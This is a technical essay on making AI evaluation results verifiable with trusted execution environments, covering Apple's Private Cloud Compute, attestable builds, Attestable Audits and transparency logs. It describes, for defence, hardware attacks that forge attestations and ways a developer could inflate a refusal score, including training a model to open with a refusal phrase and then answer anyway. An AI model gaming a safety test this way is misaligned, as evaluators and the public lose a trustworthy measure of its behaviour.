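A server running an unlisted image therefore gets no data it can read. If devices sent readable data to such a server, Apple could publish one image and run another, and only someone who compared the measurements by hand would notice. Signal's app also refuses unknown enclaves, but its accepted measurements are built into the app. PCC devices instead accept any logged release, so Apple can update its servers without updating everyone's phone.

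Apple slightly overstates its case when it calls the publication of its images an enforceable guarantee. The device checks for a log entry, but the log contains measurements of the images rather than the images themselves. Apple can run a release for up to 90 days before publishing its image. If Apple then withheld the image, researchers would notice, but users would already have sent their data. An evaluation can avoid this problem by requiring the image to be public before the test begins.

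The refusal also depends on Apple's own software. Apple writes the client, runs the log, makes the chips in the original servers and certifies their keys, so PCC protects users better against an intruder or a rogue administrator than against Apple itself. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence about the client in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They reverse-engineered the client on iOS and macOS and found that it uses the published protocol, apart from deviations in how it handles access tokens.

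### What outsiders get

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the material available to researchers, or "anyone with interest and a technical curiosity":

| Material | What an outsider can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Binary images of every production release | Compare them with the log and analyse the machine code | Most of the code comes without source |
| Source code of selected components | Read some of the code that enforces security and privacy | A subset only, under a limited-use licence |
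| Virtual Research Environment | Start a release on a Mac, send it requests, modify and debug it | An adapted kernel and start-up process, and demonstration models |

The published source includes the program on the user's device that refuses unlisted servers and the filter that decides which log messages may leave a server. The research environment includes tools for checking that the transparency log is consistent, and it needs a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 GB of memory. Apple pays up to $1 million for a report of a remote attack that runs an attacker's code on a PCC server.

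### Reading a binary instead of rebuilding it

Someone who downloads a PCC release has the finished build and can confirm that it is the logged release, but for most of the code they have no commit to rebuild and compare it with. Dittmar and colleagues add that PCC's builds are not reproducible, so rebuilding even the published source can't confirm that it matches the binaries. Reviewers therefore can't check the build step and have to work from machine code.

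One advantage of reviewing machine code is that the server runs it, so a reviewer could find a backdoor that never appeared in the repository, such as the one at SolarWinds or one that a compromised compiler inserts.

The published images are hard to inspect. Dittmar and colleagues note that the PCC binaries lack symbols, the names that help a reader work out what each function does. deeglaze points out that without source code, a customer may not know what an update from version 1.0 to 1.1 added. PCC's reviewers have this problem with every release. They can compare two images to find the code that changed, but they often have to guess why it changed.

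Binary inspection can therefore find particular flaws, but it cannot realistically show that a whole operating system has no hidden behaviour. For the example harness, publishing only the image would save the developer the work of making the build reproducible, but reviewers would have to analyse everything except the Python code as machine code. A reproducible build is worth the effort for such a small program.

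### What independent researchers found

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security company Sentry, describes a serious flaw that its researcher found through the research environment. When a PCC server starts, the program `darwin-init` downloads and unpacks software archives with full system privileges. The program added each file's name to the output folder's path without checking it, so a name containing `..` could put a file elsewhere on the disk. A function meant to validate the configuration was empty in the published source, and checking each archive's hash was optional.

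An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could use the flaw to write system files and redirect records about AI requests to their own machine. Apple registered the flaw as CVE-2026-20685, and the researcher received $150,000. This is good evidence that the published material helps outsiders find real problems. But as with the bugs in Signal's enclave, the flaw was in the genuine software, so a matching measurement did not protect against it.

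Dittmar and colleagues found a difference between the published source code and the live service. A device presents two tokens to PCC, a long-lived one that shows the user may use the service and another for a single request. The researchers overwrote the signature on the long-lived token with zeros, and the server still processed the request. The published code checks this signature, but the check appeared to be switched off in the live service. An attacker would still need a valid single-request token, so the immediate risk is small.

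This finding matters more as a warning about partial source code, because a reviewer who read the check could wrongly conclude that the server performs it. Settings outside the code may explain such differences between the code and the server's behaviour. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, has a copy of the contents list of Apple's security guide from July 2026. The list includes properties that can change a server's behaviour at run time. The example harness would have the same weakness if it read its limit on answer length from an unmeasured settings file.

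Another criticism is that a logged identity does not establish good behaviour. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested this on a small imitation of PCC. They wrote two image-processing servers, put both servers' measurements in their own log, and had a client check the signature and the log entry. Both servers passed and returned identical JPEGs for all 27 photographs, but one also saved about 48 KB of data from a training step on each photograph.

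That data was enough to recover a small copy of the picture. For a neuron in the first layer of the network they used, the gradients (the changes that training would make) satisfy

∇W = x · ∇b

where x is the input image, ∇W is the gradient of the neuron's weights and ∇b is the gradient of its bias, a single number. Dividing ∇W by ∇b gives x. The recovered 64 × 64 pixel images matched the originals almost exactly.

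The result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers approved the dishonest server themselves. They do not claim that Apple trains on users' photographs. On the real PCC, outsiders could also inspect the dishonest server's binary, and the server would need a way to send the data out, because Apple's design erases the disk's encryption keys at every restart. Still, the experiment correctly shows that a reviewer must check what a listed image stores and where it can send data.

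### Extending PCC to Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple announced that some PCC requests would run on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that these servers combine Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

Apple does not own the Google Cloud data centres, so it keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. A genuine chip could still be in a tampered machine, and the ledger makes it harder to add such a machine unnoticed. Apple did not say in its announcement whether outsiders can read the ledger. When Apple adds servers to its own data centres, a third party observes, and Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of these procedures.

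Apple also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. A root of trust is the hardware or key on which all later checks depend. Someone who stole Intel's signing keys, for example, could forge an Intel report but would still need to deceive another vendor's hardware. InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising a single vendor is not enough to break the verification. The requirement protects against false measurements but not against flaws in approved software. Husain and Nguyen point out that the new arrangement adds vendors, firmware and supply chains that users must trust.

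Apple plans to publish all the binaries, as it does for its own servers, and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. The larger change is to the host, the software that runs underneath the virtual machines. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for PCC. *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (Converge Digest, 2026), a report on a talk by Apple's head of security engineering, states that the servers' signed measurements cover the host as well as the virtual machine.

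Ordinary Google Cloud customers get less, since they cannot rebuild even the firmware of their own virtual machines. However, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla do not say whether outsiders can rebuild PCC's host stack and get the measured image.

Much of this was still a plan in June. Apple said it would add the full set of protections gradually over the summer and update its security guide later in the year. The contents list that ConductAtlas copied in July has no chapter on Google Cloud.

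### Who can refuse in an evaluation

In PCC, the user has data that the server needs and withholds it from unlisted software. An evaluation can have two parties in a similar position: an auditor with confidential prompts and a developer with secret weights. Each can encrypt their files and release the key only if

the hardware's signature is valid and m ∈ L

where m is the reported measurement and L is the set of measurements in the log. Husain and Nguyen use the same rule to describe a PCC client.

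Suppose the auditor encrypts the example harness's 500 prompts. If the developer starts an unlisted image with a more lenient scorer, the auditor's server does not release the key, so the image cannot decrypt the prompts. The developer could still list the doctored image first, so the auditor should accept only listed images that someone they trust has reviewed. A phone user cannot review every PCC release, but an auditor with one harness can rebuild it and read the scorer. The auditor should also check that the harness cannot send the prompts to the developer.

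The developer can apply the same rule to the weights, after checking that the harness will not copy them. This protects the developer's property, but the public still needs the auditor's key to protect the score, because the developer has no reason to refuse an image that inflates it.

Requiring a new key release for each launch also lets the auditor count the runs. A developer who started the test ten times could not publish the best result as if it were the only one. This works only if the harness runs the prompts once per launch and cannot save the key. A reviewer can check both conditions in the code.

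Key release alone cannot prevent a faked score. A PCC server needs the user's question even to fake an answer, but a program can print "94 percent" without receiving any prompts. Readers of the score therefore also have to check that its signed measurement belongs to a listed and reviewed image. For a public benchmark with openly available weights, neither party has anything to withhold, so this check is the only chance to reject an unlisted image. A regulator could make it a rule to reject scores from unlisted images.

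An auditor who doesn't want to verify hardware signatures can have a separate service do it. Intel announced in April 2025 that its Trust Authority could check certain Google Cloud virtual machines and issue tokens used to release keys. This separates the verifier from the cloud provider, but Intel also makes the processors it checks.

### One log for everyone

If the list of approved images were private, the developer could also deceive reviewers by giving an academic reviewer an image with a strict scorer and the auditor one with a lenient scorer, both labelled version 1.0. Each image would match the measurement its recipient had received. If the auditor's server accepts only measurements in a public log, the developer has to list the lenient image too. The reviewer can then see an entry they have never examined and ask for the image behind it.

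*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a design for processing data from many devices, relies on the same effect. Devices check for a log entry before accepting a program, so outsiders can use the log to list every program a device could ever accept.

This works only if everyone sees the same log. Transparency logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one root hash remains. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, about a log of phone software, describes two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree, and needs only about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one.

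Neither proof stops the log's operator from keeping two logs and showing different people different ones. Apple's rules for website certificate logs forbid this. People can detect it only by comparing the root hashes they received. PCC makes it harder to single out a victim because requests go through an outside company's relay, which hides the user's IP address. In an evaluation, however, the developer knows who the auditor is. The auditor should therefore publish the root hash along with the score, so that reviewers and the public can check that they saw the same log.

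## Attestable builds: hardware vouches for the build

Outsiders cannot rebuild Apple's PCC images, so the public log shows which software ran but not which source code it came from. An attestable build, in which a TEE's signature covers both the source and the output, can tie the software to its source code without a rebuild. *Attestable builds*, by Hugenroth, Lins, Mayrhofer and Beresford, describes a working prototype. An attestable build takes much less engineering than a reproducible one, but outsiders have to trust a chip maker, and researchers have since found a way to forge the signatures of one generation of AMD processors.

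An earlier article on AWS's community site used the term "attestable build" for a reproducible build compiled inside a TEE. Hugenroth and colleagues do not require builds to be reproducible, so two builds of the same source may produce different bytes.

### The build step by step

The prototype runs on AWS Nitro and takes its jobs from GitHub Actions. It would build the example harness like this:

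1. A new commit triggers the build, and a control program on the host starts a fresh enclave from a public image, which the hardware measures.
2. Inside the enclave, a program called the Enclave Client starts a sandbox for untrusted code.
3. The sandbox downloads the repository, including the build instructions, and hashes the whole snapshot. It passes this hash to the Enclave Client before any build script runs.
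4. The sandbox runs the build.
5. The sandbox hashes the output, which here is the container image, and passes on that hash too.
6. The Enclave Client asks the hardware to sign three values together: the measurement of the enclave's own image, the source hash and the output hash.
7. The host publishes the signed record in a transparency log and shuts the enclave down.

The hardware signs (p, c, d), where p is the builder's measurement, c identifies the source and d is the image digest. Someone who downloads the harness hashes it and compares the result with d. They also check that c is the commit the reviewer read and that p belongs to a builder they trust. These checks take seconds and don't require the compiler or the packages.

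### Why the source hash stays outside the sandbox

The launch measurement does not cover what happens inside the enclave later, and a build runs whatever commands the repository contains. If the program that stores the source hash ran unprotected alongside the build, a developer could commit a doctored scorer and a build script that overwrites the stored hash with the reviewed commit's hash. The hardware would then sign a record linking the reviewed commit to the doctored image.

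The Enclave Client prevents this by accepting a source hash only once, before the build starts. The output hash doesn't need this protection, because a false one would not match the downloaded image. Current TEEs generally cannot run one enclave inside another, so a software sandbox has to isolate the build from the Enclave Client. Malicious code that escaped the sandbox could falsify the record.

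*Kettle* describes a later system, from the company Confidential.ai, that runs on AMD and Intel hardware and has no inner sandbox yet. The system writes a SLSA provenance statement inside the same virtual machine that runs the build, and the hardware signs the statement's hash. Existing supply-chain tools can read this format. But a build script that took control of the virtual machine could probably write a false statement and have the hardware sign it. The paper argues that its planned restrictions on build scripts are not necessary for the cryptographic chain to hold. The signatures would still be valid after such an attack, but they would not show that the statement is true.

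The source hash also covers only what is in the repository. *Attestable builds* claims in its comparison table that the method enforces "hermetic" builds, but says in the text that builds may use the internet. The developer therefore still needs a lockfile with hashes, which is part of the snapshot and so part of c.

### What the prototype built, and how fast

The researchers tested the prototype on five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible (ipxe, hello, gprolog, scheme48 and neovim), as well as the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler, XZ Utils and three smaller programs. The prototype built them all without changes to their source code. A project that already uses GitHub Actions typically has to change fewer than ten lines of its workflow file.

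They timed each build three times in an ordinary sandbox, in the enclave, and in the enclave with gVisor, a hardened sandbox that intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system. The rows for single programs cover only the build step:

| | Ordinary sandbox | Enclave | Enclave with gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min (+14%) | 2 h 14 min (+62%) |
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min (+18%) | 79 min (+48%) |
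| neovim | 185 s | 167 s (−10%) | 312 s (+69%) |
| ipxe | 53 s | 49 s (−8%) | 196 s (+271%) |

Starting the enclave took another 42 seconds on average, which an operator could avoid by keeping some enclaves ready. The 2025 conference version and the May preprint of *Attestable builds* both report the 42 seconds and the 14 percent. Both introductions also give the overhead of hardened sandboxes as "up to 68%", but the published evaluation reports 62 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The worst case was also higher than 68 percent, since ipxe took almost four times as long.

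Clang accounts for most of the total, so the 14 percent mainly reflects one very large program. Some small builds were faster in the enclave, probably because it keeps all its files in memory. The example harness should take a few minutes to build, and an auditor could easily accept the slower, hardened sandbox for something built once per release. But the researchers tested programs, not container images, so the developer would have to check whether a Docker build works inside the sandbox.

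### What the formal proof assumes

The researchers also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on security protocols. Tamarin found ways to alter the code, the output and the builder's image, and to pass off a copy of a repository as the original, but only when the model omitted the verifier's checks.

The model assumes the TEE works and nobody can forge its signatures. It also assumes the log is honest and enough independent witnesses watch it to stop the operator from showing different people different versions. Because the model covers only the messages between the parties, it cannot rule out a bug in the prototype or an escape from the sandbox.

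Some of the results follow almost directly from the model's setup. For instance, one proof shows that the recorded source hash equals the hash of the code whenever the verifier has checked that they match. This is useful evidence that the protocol has no missing step, but the main risks are in the proof's assumptions.

### Compared with a reproducible build

Reproducibility can take a lot of work. *Attestable builds* reports that Debian needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of packages that did not build reproducibly fell from 6.1 percent in the 2017 release to 2.0 percent in the 2023 release, and *Attestable builds* infers that the remaining packages are especially difficult.

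In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of "testing", the staging area for the next release, if nobody can reproduce it, and blocks updates that make an existing package unreproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported success rates above 98 percent on every type of processor, and gave mid-2027 as the expected date of the next release.

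In *Re*, a follow-up to the announcement, Gevers (2026) allows for exceptions and distinguishes two kinds of test. The first is a stress test of a package's build. The second tries to recreate the exact package that Debian has published, using its recorded environment. Gevers argues that the second test matters more because it covers the files people actually use, though some developers call it easy. An auditor also needs to check the files that were actually used.

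For the example harness, Debian's progress weakens the case for attestable builds. The harness is small, its source is public, and a version based on the next Debian release could start from system packages that are nearly all reproducible. Anyone can also rebuild the harness later, while a developer who skipped the TEE at build time cannot add its signature afterwards.

The case is much stronger when the source is private. *Attestable Audit* describes a version for this situation, in which the hardware signs a hash of three values:

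(h_S, h_Conf, m_B)

Here h_S is the hash of the source, h_Conf the hash of the build settings, and m_B the measurement that the finished program will have in a TEE. The builder computes m_B itself, so the record covers both the build link and the measurement link. An outsider can compare m_B with the measurement in the score's hardware attestation without receiving the source or the image. Someone the outsider trusts still has to read the source and confirm that its hash is h_S. If the developer also wants to hide the source from the build machine's operator, Kettle lets the developer verify the builder first and then send the files over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

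Attestable builds also suit programs whose builds can never be deterministic. Phone firmware, for example, may contain a signed component, and many signature schemes use a new random number for each signature.

*Attestable builds* proposes a level 4 for SLSA's Build track, with one version for reproducible builds and another for attestable ones. SLSA has not adopted it, and Kettle claims only level 3. If SLSA adds the level, a verifier would need to know which version an image met, because trusting a reproducible build requires at least one honest rebuilder, while trusting an attestable build requires an honest chip maker and a chip that nobody has broken.

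A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace both by showing mathematically that a given compiler turned given source code into a given program. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* takes this approach. *Attestable builds* describes the necessary cryptography as heavy and slow.

### Several vendors, one reproducible build

A developer can reduce the dependence on one chip maker by running the same reproducible build on hardware from several, such as AMD, Intel and Arm. If the builds give the digests d₁, d₂ and d₃, the verifier accepts the image only if

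d₁ = d₂ = d₃

An attacker would have to falsify all three records to get a doctored image accepted. The verifier therefore needs only one of the three vendors to be trustworthy, and doesn't need to know which. The build must be reproducible, because otherwise even honest builders would produce different digests.

Ordinary rebuilders offer similar protection, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they all use the same vulnerable processor. With attestable builds, outsiders can check this in the signed records. The records do not help against a fault that all the builds share, such as a backdoored compiler in a common build image or a malicious package in the lockfile.

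An outsider also has to trace the builder's own measurement p to source code. A second attestable build could provide that link, but its builder would need checking too. *Attestable builds* therefore recommends that the first image be reproducible and start from as little existing code as possible. The prototype does not yet meet this recommendation. Its image is about 1.5 gigabytes and includes the compilers, and the researchers leave a fully verified version as an engineering task.

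Confidential.ai states that Kettle's image is already reproducible. An auditor could rebuild the image once per release, add its measurement to a list of trusted builders, and then check any number of harnesses without rebuilding them. This could save a lot of time for an organisation that checks hundreds of harness images, though rebuilding Kettle's image may be more work than rebuilding one small harness.

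### Attacks on the hardware

*Attestable builds* gives three reasons attacks on TEEs are less harmful to builds than to other uses. Many attacks only reveal secrets, and a public build has none. An attacker who wants to change the output has to act during the build. And a signed record includes the firmware version, so verifiers can reject records from versions with known flaws, and developers can rebuild the affected software.

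The BadRAM attack, published in 2025, let an attacker run one image on an AMD processor while the hardware reported the measurement of another, which would be enough to fake a build. But the attack could not falsify the firmware version, so once AMD released a fix, verifiers could reject records from unpatched machines.

The argument fails for one generation of processors. AMD's signing key depends on a secret root seed in each chip and on the firmware version. The chip starts from the root seed s₂₅₅ and repeatedly computes

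sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

where H is a hash function. Firmware with security version v gets a value derived from sᵥ. Nobody can run H backwards, so old firmware cannot compute the key of a newer version.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They first used an old decryption flaw to run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that store the seed, but not writes. In one version of the attack, the attacker sets a single fuse to 1, restarts the machine and checks whether the signing key has changed. If it has, the original bit was 0. After 256 rounds, the attacker knows the whole seed and can sign reports for any firmware version.

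The attack requires full control of the host's software and firmware but no physical access. Cloud operators have that control, as do AI developers with their own servers. Rejecting old firmware no longer helps, because the attacker can forge a report that lists the newest version. The attacker can also sign a record of a build that never took place. The last resort in *Attestable builds* for a broken chip model is to revoke everything built on it and rebuild on newer hardware. An auditor should refuse all build records from Milan processors.

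Newer hardware is vulnerable too. In TEE.fail, one of the attacks Shen and Qin survey, researchers probed a server's memory connections and extracted a key that Intel's TDX uses to certify its reports. Kettle excludes such physical attacks from its threat model. For an evaluation, that exclusion is safe only if the build runs on a machine that the model's developer cannot physically access. *Attestable builds* reports no known successful attacks on Nitro's integrity but notes that researchers have less access to that hardware.

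How much these attacks matter depends on what the verifier already trusts. Most software doesn't run in a TEE, so users of an attestable build have to trust a chip maker they could otherwise ignore. The example harness already runs in a TEE, so someone who could forge that chip maker's reports could forge the score directly, without tampering with the build. Building the harness on the same chip maker's hardware therefore requires little additional trust, although it adds a second machine that an attacker could target.

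### Approving and revoking a harness

The prototype's log contains only build records. For a production system, the researchers suggest two further kinds of entry: a SourceAudit, in which an auditor approves a source snapshot, and a RevocationNotice, which warns of a flaw found later. The entries for the example harness could look like this:

```
Build
  builder:    <measurement p>
  source:     <commit c>
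  output:     <image digest d>
  signed by:  TEE hardware

SourceAudit
  source:     <commit c>
  standard:   refusal-scorer review, version 1
  signed by:  auditor

RevocationNotice
  source:     <commit c>
  reason:     scorer counts empty answers as refusals
  signed by:  auditor
```

Before anyone finds the flaw, the log contains only the first two entries. A verifier who wants to rely on a score of 94 percent first confirms that the score's hardware attestation belongs to the image with digest d. They then check three things in the log:

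1. A build entry links d to commit c, with a genuine hardware signature and a builder on the verifier's list.
2. An auditor they trust has approved c, to a standard they accept.
3. No revocation notice applies to the commit, the image, the builder or the processor model.

The third check takes the most work. An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is present, so someone has to read the whole log to confirm that an entry is absent. The researchers propose that independent monitors do this and regularly issue short proofs covering all three points. The verifier then asks several monitors for recent proofs, because older ones could predate a revocation.

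Suppose a researcher notices, a month after publication, that the scorer counts empty answers as refusals. The auditor adds the revocation notice, and from then on the third check fails. The build entry and the approval stay in the log, so everyone can see who approved the faulty scorer. The score's hardware attestation also remains valid, because that image did output 94 percent. People who checked the score before the notice will not learn of the problem unless they check again.

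The developer then fixes the scorer in a new commit, which needs a new build, approval and reference value. The model must be tested again unless the harness saved its answers in a form that others can verify. If 20 of the 470 refusals were empty answers and the new scorer counts them as failures, the score falls to 90 percent.

An evaluation also needs a rule about who may revoke. Under the paper's scheme, software and hardware vendors would publish these notices, but a developer has little reason to report a scorer bug that inflated its score, and could use a trivial bug as an excuse to withdraw a poor one. The auditor should therefore be able to revoke without the developer's consent, and each notice should explain how the flaw affects the score. An old library that the scorer never uses may justify a new image without casting doubt on past results.

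If the build record came from a Milan processor and that hardware is revoked, the source code may still be sound, and the developer can rebuild the same commit on another chip. If the build is reproducible, the new image has the same digest d, so the new record also covers the image that produced the old score. Otherwise, the digest changes, the old score belongs to an image that no longer has a trustworthy record, and the developer has to run the whole evaluation again. This is a good reason to make the harness reproducible even when a TEE signs its build.

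## Attestable Audits: a public base image with confidential tests

The example harness keeps its prompts confidential but publishes its scorer. Some auditors want to hide the scorer too, so that developers can't train a model to satisfy it. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits for this situation. The hardware measures only a public base image. The auditor encrypts its code and test data, the developer encrypts its model weights, and the base image receives them at run time and hashes them into the signed record. This protects both sides' secrets, but the public has to trust someone else to review the code that computes the score.

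### From an empty enclave to a signed score

Before the test, the auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the data. For the refusal test, the audit code would be the scorer and the loop that sends prompts to the model, and the data would be the 500 prompts. The audit then runs as follows:

1. The host starts a fresh enclave from the base image. The enclave creates a pair of keys, and the hardware signs the public key together with the measurement.
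2. The developer verifies the signature, compares the measurement with that of a base image they trust, and encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
3. The auditor makes the same checks and sends the audit code and data in the same way.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox. The code outputs a single aggregate result.
5. The enclave hashes what it received, and the hardware signs the hashes and the result.
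6. The enclave publishes the result and the signed record in a transparency log, then shuts down.

The checks in steps 2 and 3 also expose an enclave running in debug mode. AWS gives such an enclave a measurement of all zeros, which matches no trusted image.

The final record is

A = (m, H(M), H(AC + AD), R, σ)

where m is the measurement of the base image, M the tested weights, AC the audit code, AD the audit data, R the result and σ the hardware's signature over the rest. The plus sign means that one hash covers the code and the data together.

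| Part of the record | What it identifies | Who can trace it to something readable |
|---|---|---|
| m | The base image | Anyone, if its source is public and the build is reproducible |
| H(M) | The weights | Nobody can read weights as code, but the developer can show which model they belong to |
| H(AC + AD) | The scorer, the test loop and the prompts | The auditor and the regulator |
| R | The score | Everyone |

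In the formula r = M(d, f), the image digest d now covers only the base image, so a measurement that matches the reference value no longer identifies the scorer.

The paper's pseudocode has two problems, both easy to fix. First, it passes only the two hashes to the hardware and publishes the audit result, R, separately, whereas the text describes a record that ties the hashes to R. If someone built the system exactly from the pseudocode, a developer could attach a score of 96 percent to the record of a run that scored 94. Second, the pseudocode computes the hashes after the audit has run. Computing them first, as an attestable build does with its source hash, would be safer.

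### Linking the test to the model people use

The design has two more protocols, one for use before the audit and one for use after it.

Before the audit, a developer can compress a model that is too large for the enclave. A TEE does the compression and signs the hashes of both versions, so outsiders can confirm that the tested weights came from the full model, though not that the two versions behave the same way. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the audit of the compressed model is then a valid approximation. This is doubtful when the exact score matters, because the uncompressed model scored 58.9 percent on MMLU on a GPU, while the compressed model scored 51.4 percent in the enclave, a difference of about 37 answers in 500.

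After the audit, the developer can serve the model to users from a TEE that rejects any weights whose hash is not in the earlier records. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model's hash, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit result. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that a developer may have an incentive to test one version of a model and sell another, and this setup addresses that problem. The user learns that the model they are using got the reported score, but still can't see how the audit code calculated it.

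### What different readers can check

If the build scripts are public and the build is reproducible, anyone can rebuild the base image and compare its measurement with m. They can also read the code that receives the files, hashes them and reports the result. These checks would show that the hashes are correct, but not that the score is meaningful, because the base image would also correctly hash audit code that only prints "94 percent".

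The regulator can hash its copy of the audit code and data and compare the result with the record. A match shows that the code it reviewed produced the score. The hashes match only if the regulator's copy contains the same bytes, packed in the same way. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026), a system for certifying confidential datasets, models and software, hashes a plain archive of the code because its hash is predictable, unlike those of Docker image layers. The code must also be readable. If the auditor uploads a compiled program, the regulator needs a rebuild or an attestable build to link it to its source.

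Everyone else sees only whether the audit's hash stays the same. If the records for five models contain the same hash, the auditor can't have given one of them an easier test. But a member of the public can't tell whether the scorer counts empty answers as refusals. If the hash changes, they also can't tell whether the auditor corrected a typo in a prompt or replaced the scorer, because one hash covers both.

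### Rebuilding the base image

Schnabl and colleagues write that anyone can rebuild and inspect the exact evaluation environment, and they compare this to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. The comparison is misleading because outsiders can't rebuild Apple's images. The claim about rebuilding also describes the design better than what the researchers released for the prototype, since the paper links to no code and lists no expected measurement.

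The first author's GitHub account does have related code from a master's project, which chrisschnabl, in *Haven*, describes as a framework for running safety benchmarks in Nitro enclaves. The repository has no releases, and its main instructions give neither an expected measurement nor a procedure for comparing two builds. They tell the reader to run:

```
cd enclave && cargo build
make build-docker && make build-eif && make run-enclave
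```

This folder contains an early prototype without the benchmarks, which are in other folders. An outsider could therefore build an enclave but would have no official measurement to compare it with. AWS does better in its guide to reproducible enclaves, which lists the measurements readers should get for its example program. It gives separate values for Intel-compatible and Arm processors because the same source produces a different image on each.

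Haven also seems to divide the software differently from the paper. Its documentation lists stages for sending the language model, the dataset and a BERT model (a small language model the prototype uses for scoring) to the enclave, but none for audit code. The rest of the scorer therefore appears to be in the image, where the measurement covers it. That is better for public review if the signed record includes a hash of the BERT model, since a different scoring model could change the result.

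Even a carefully pinned Nitro image contains files that outsiders can't easily rebuild. AWS supplies compiled versions of the kernel, the first program that starts and the driver that connects the enclave to the hypervisor. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) compared copies from an AWS machine, AWS's repository and a fresh build, and found that the start-up program and the driver each had a different hash in all three. Anyone rebuilding the image would have to use AWS's files to get the official measurement. This requires little extra trust, because AWS already controls the hypervisor and signs the record, but the public can't trace the whole base image to source code.

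Trail of Bits also recommends comparing PCR1 and PCR2 as well as PCR0. PCR0 hashes the parts of the image in one continuous sequence without marking where each part ends, so someone could move bytes from one part to the next without changing the hash. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this, but the extra comparison takes almost no effort.

### Audit code that the developer can't read

The developer has to let code it can't see run beside valuable weights. Its main protection is the public base image, which sandboxes the audit code and limits what leaves the enclave. A count of refusals among 500 prompts has 501 possible values, so a malicious auditor could use it to leak less than 9 bits per run, while an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter has about 32 billion bits. A free-text result could leak much more, and the paper requires a single result but sets no maximum size.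 The developer should therefore confirm that the base image accepts only a number as the result.

The auditor has a similar concern about the developer's code. For Llama, the code that runs the model is public and can be part of the base image, so the developer uploads only weights. A developer with a secret architecture would have to upload code too. The paper's pseudocode puts the model and the audit code in the same sandbox, where hostile model code might be able to change the score.

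*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticises the Cocos AI platform for a similar weakness. The platform's manifest lists the programs and datasets in a joint computation but doesn't restrict how they interact. 2cVM adds verifiable rules for how programs can interact and what data they can release. For an evaluation, a suitable rule would let the model receive a prompt and return an answer without access to the scorer.

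### Secret tests and public review

Bucknall and colleagues argue for keeping test data secret because a developer who sees the prompts could train on them, even by accident, and because some prompts contain dangerous information, for example about cyberattacks. They also argue for hiding the evaluation methods and metrics, because developers may otherwise optimise for the metric rather than for what it is meant to measure.

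The argument for hiding metrics is weaker than the one for hiding data. If the scorer counts any answer that begins with "I can't help" as a refusal, a developer could train the model to start with those words and then give the harmful answer anyway. Hiding the scorer makes this harder, but it also hides the flaw from people who could report it. Auditors have three ways to let others review a test without giving it away.

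**The code should be public and only the data hidden.** The example harness works this way, as does TikTok's ManaTEE, which can run the public Language Model Evaluation Harness on a confidential model inside a TEE. Akkus and Rimac also assume that the code is public and only the assets are confidential. The signed record then needs separate hashes for the code and the data, so that the public can trace the code hash to source code. Reviewers should also check what the hidden data can control. For example, if the data file sets how empty answers are counted, part of the scorer is still secret.

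A regulator or second auditor can vouch for the hidden part of the audit by reading the secret code and prompts and signing a statement about their hash, like the approval entries that *Attestable builds* proposes. For a refusal test, the statement should also cover whether the prompts are harmful requests. The public has to trust the reviewer, who should not depend on the auditor or the developer for work. Each additional reviewer could leak the test.

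**The auditor can disclose the test after retiring it.** They publish the code and data, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with the old records. The auditor can't substitute a better-looking test, because its hash would differ. This gives the auditor a strong reason to write a test that will withstand later criticism. However, the review may come years after people relied on the score, and some prompts will always be too dangerous to publish.

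For most evaluations, it is best to publish the code from the start and the prompts after they are retired. A second reviewer is most useful for prompts that can never be published.

### Why the hash needs a random salt

A hash does not hide content that people can guess. Suppose the auditor publishes the scorer but keeps its limit on answer length in a secret settings file, and the record contains that file's hash. If the limit is between 1 and 4,096 tokens, the developer could use a laptop to hash all 4,096 possible files and find the match in under a second.

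*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) states that hashes of private values reveal nothing about the values. This is true in practice only if the values are hard to guess. A single hash of 500 unpublished prompts would probably be safe. Hashing each prompt separately would be riskier, because a developer could hash every request in public collections of harmful prompts and learn which ones were in the test.

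The solution is to add a long random number, called a salt, before hashing:

C = H(s ‖ x)

Here x is the secret content and s is a random 256-bit salt. C is a commitment, which hides x until the auditor reveals it and prevents the auditor from changing x in the meantime. To test a guess about x, the developer would also have to guess s, which is not feasible.

The auditor sends the salt s to the enclave along with the content, and the enclave computes C. The regulator also needs s to check the match. The salt must stay secret until the auditor discloses the test, unlike password salts, which websites often store next to the hashes. The auditor should reuse s for every model given the same test, because otherwise C would change each time and the public couldn't tell that the models were given the same prompts.

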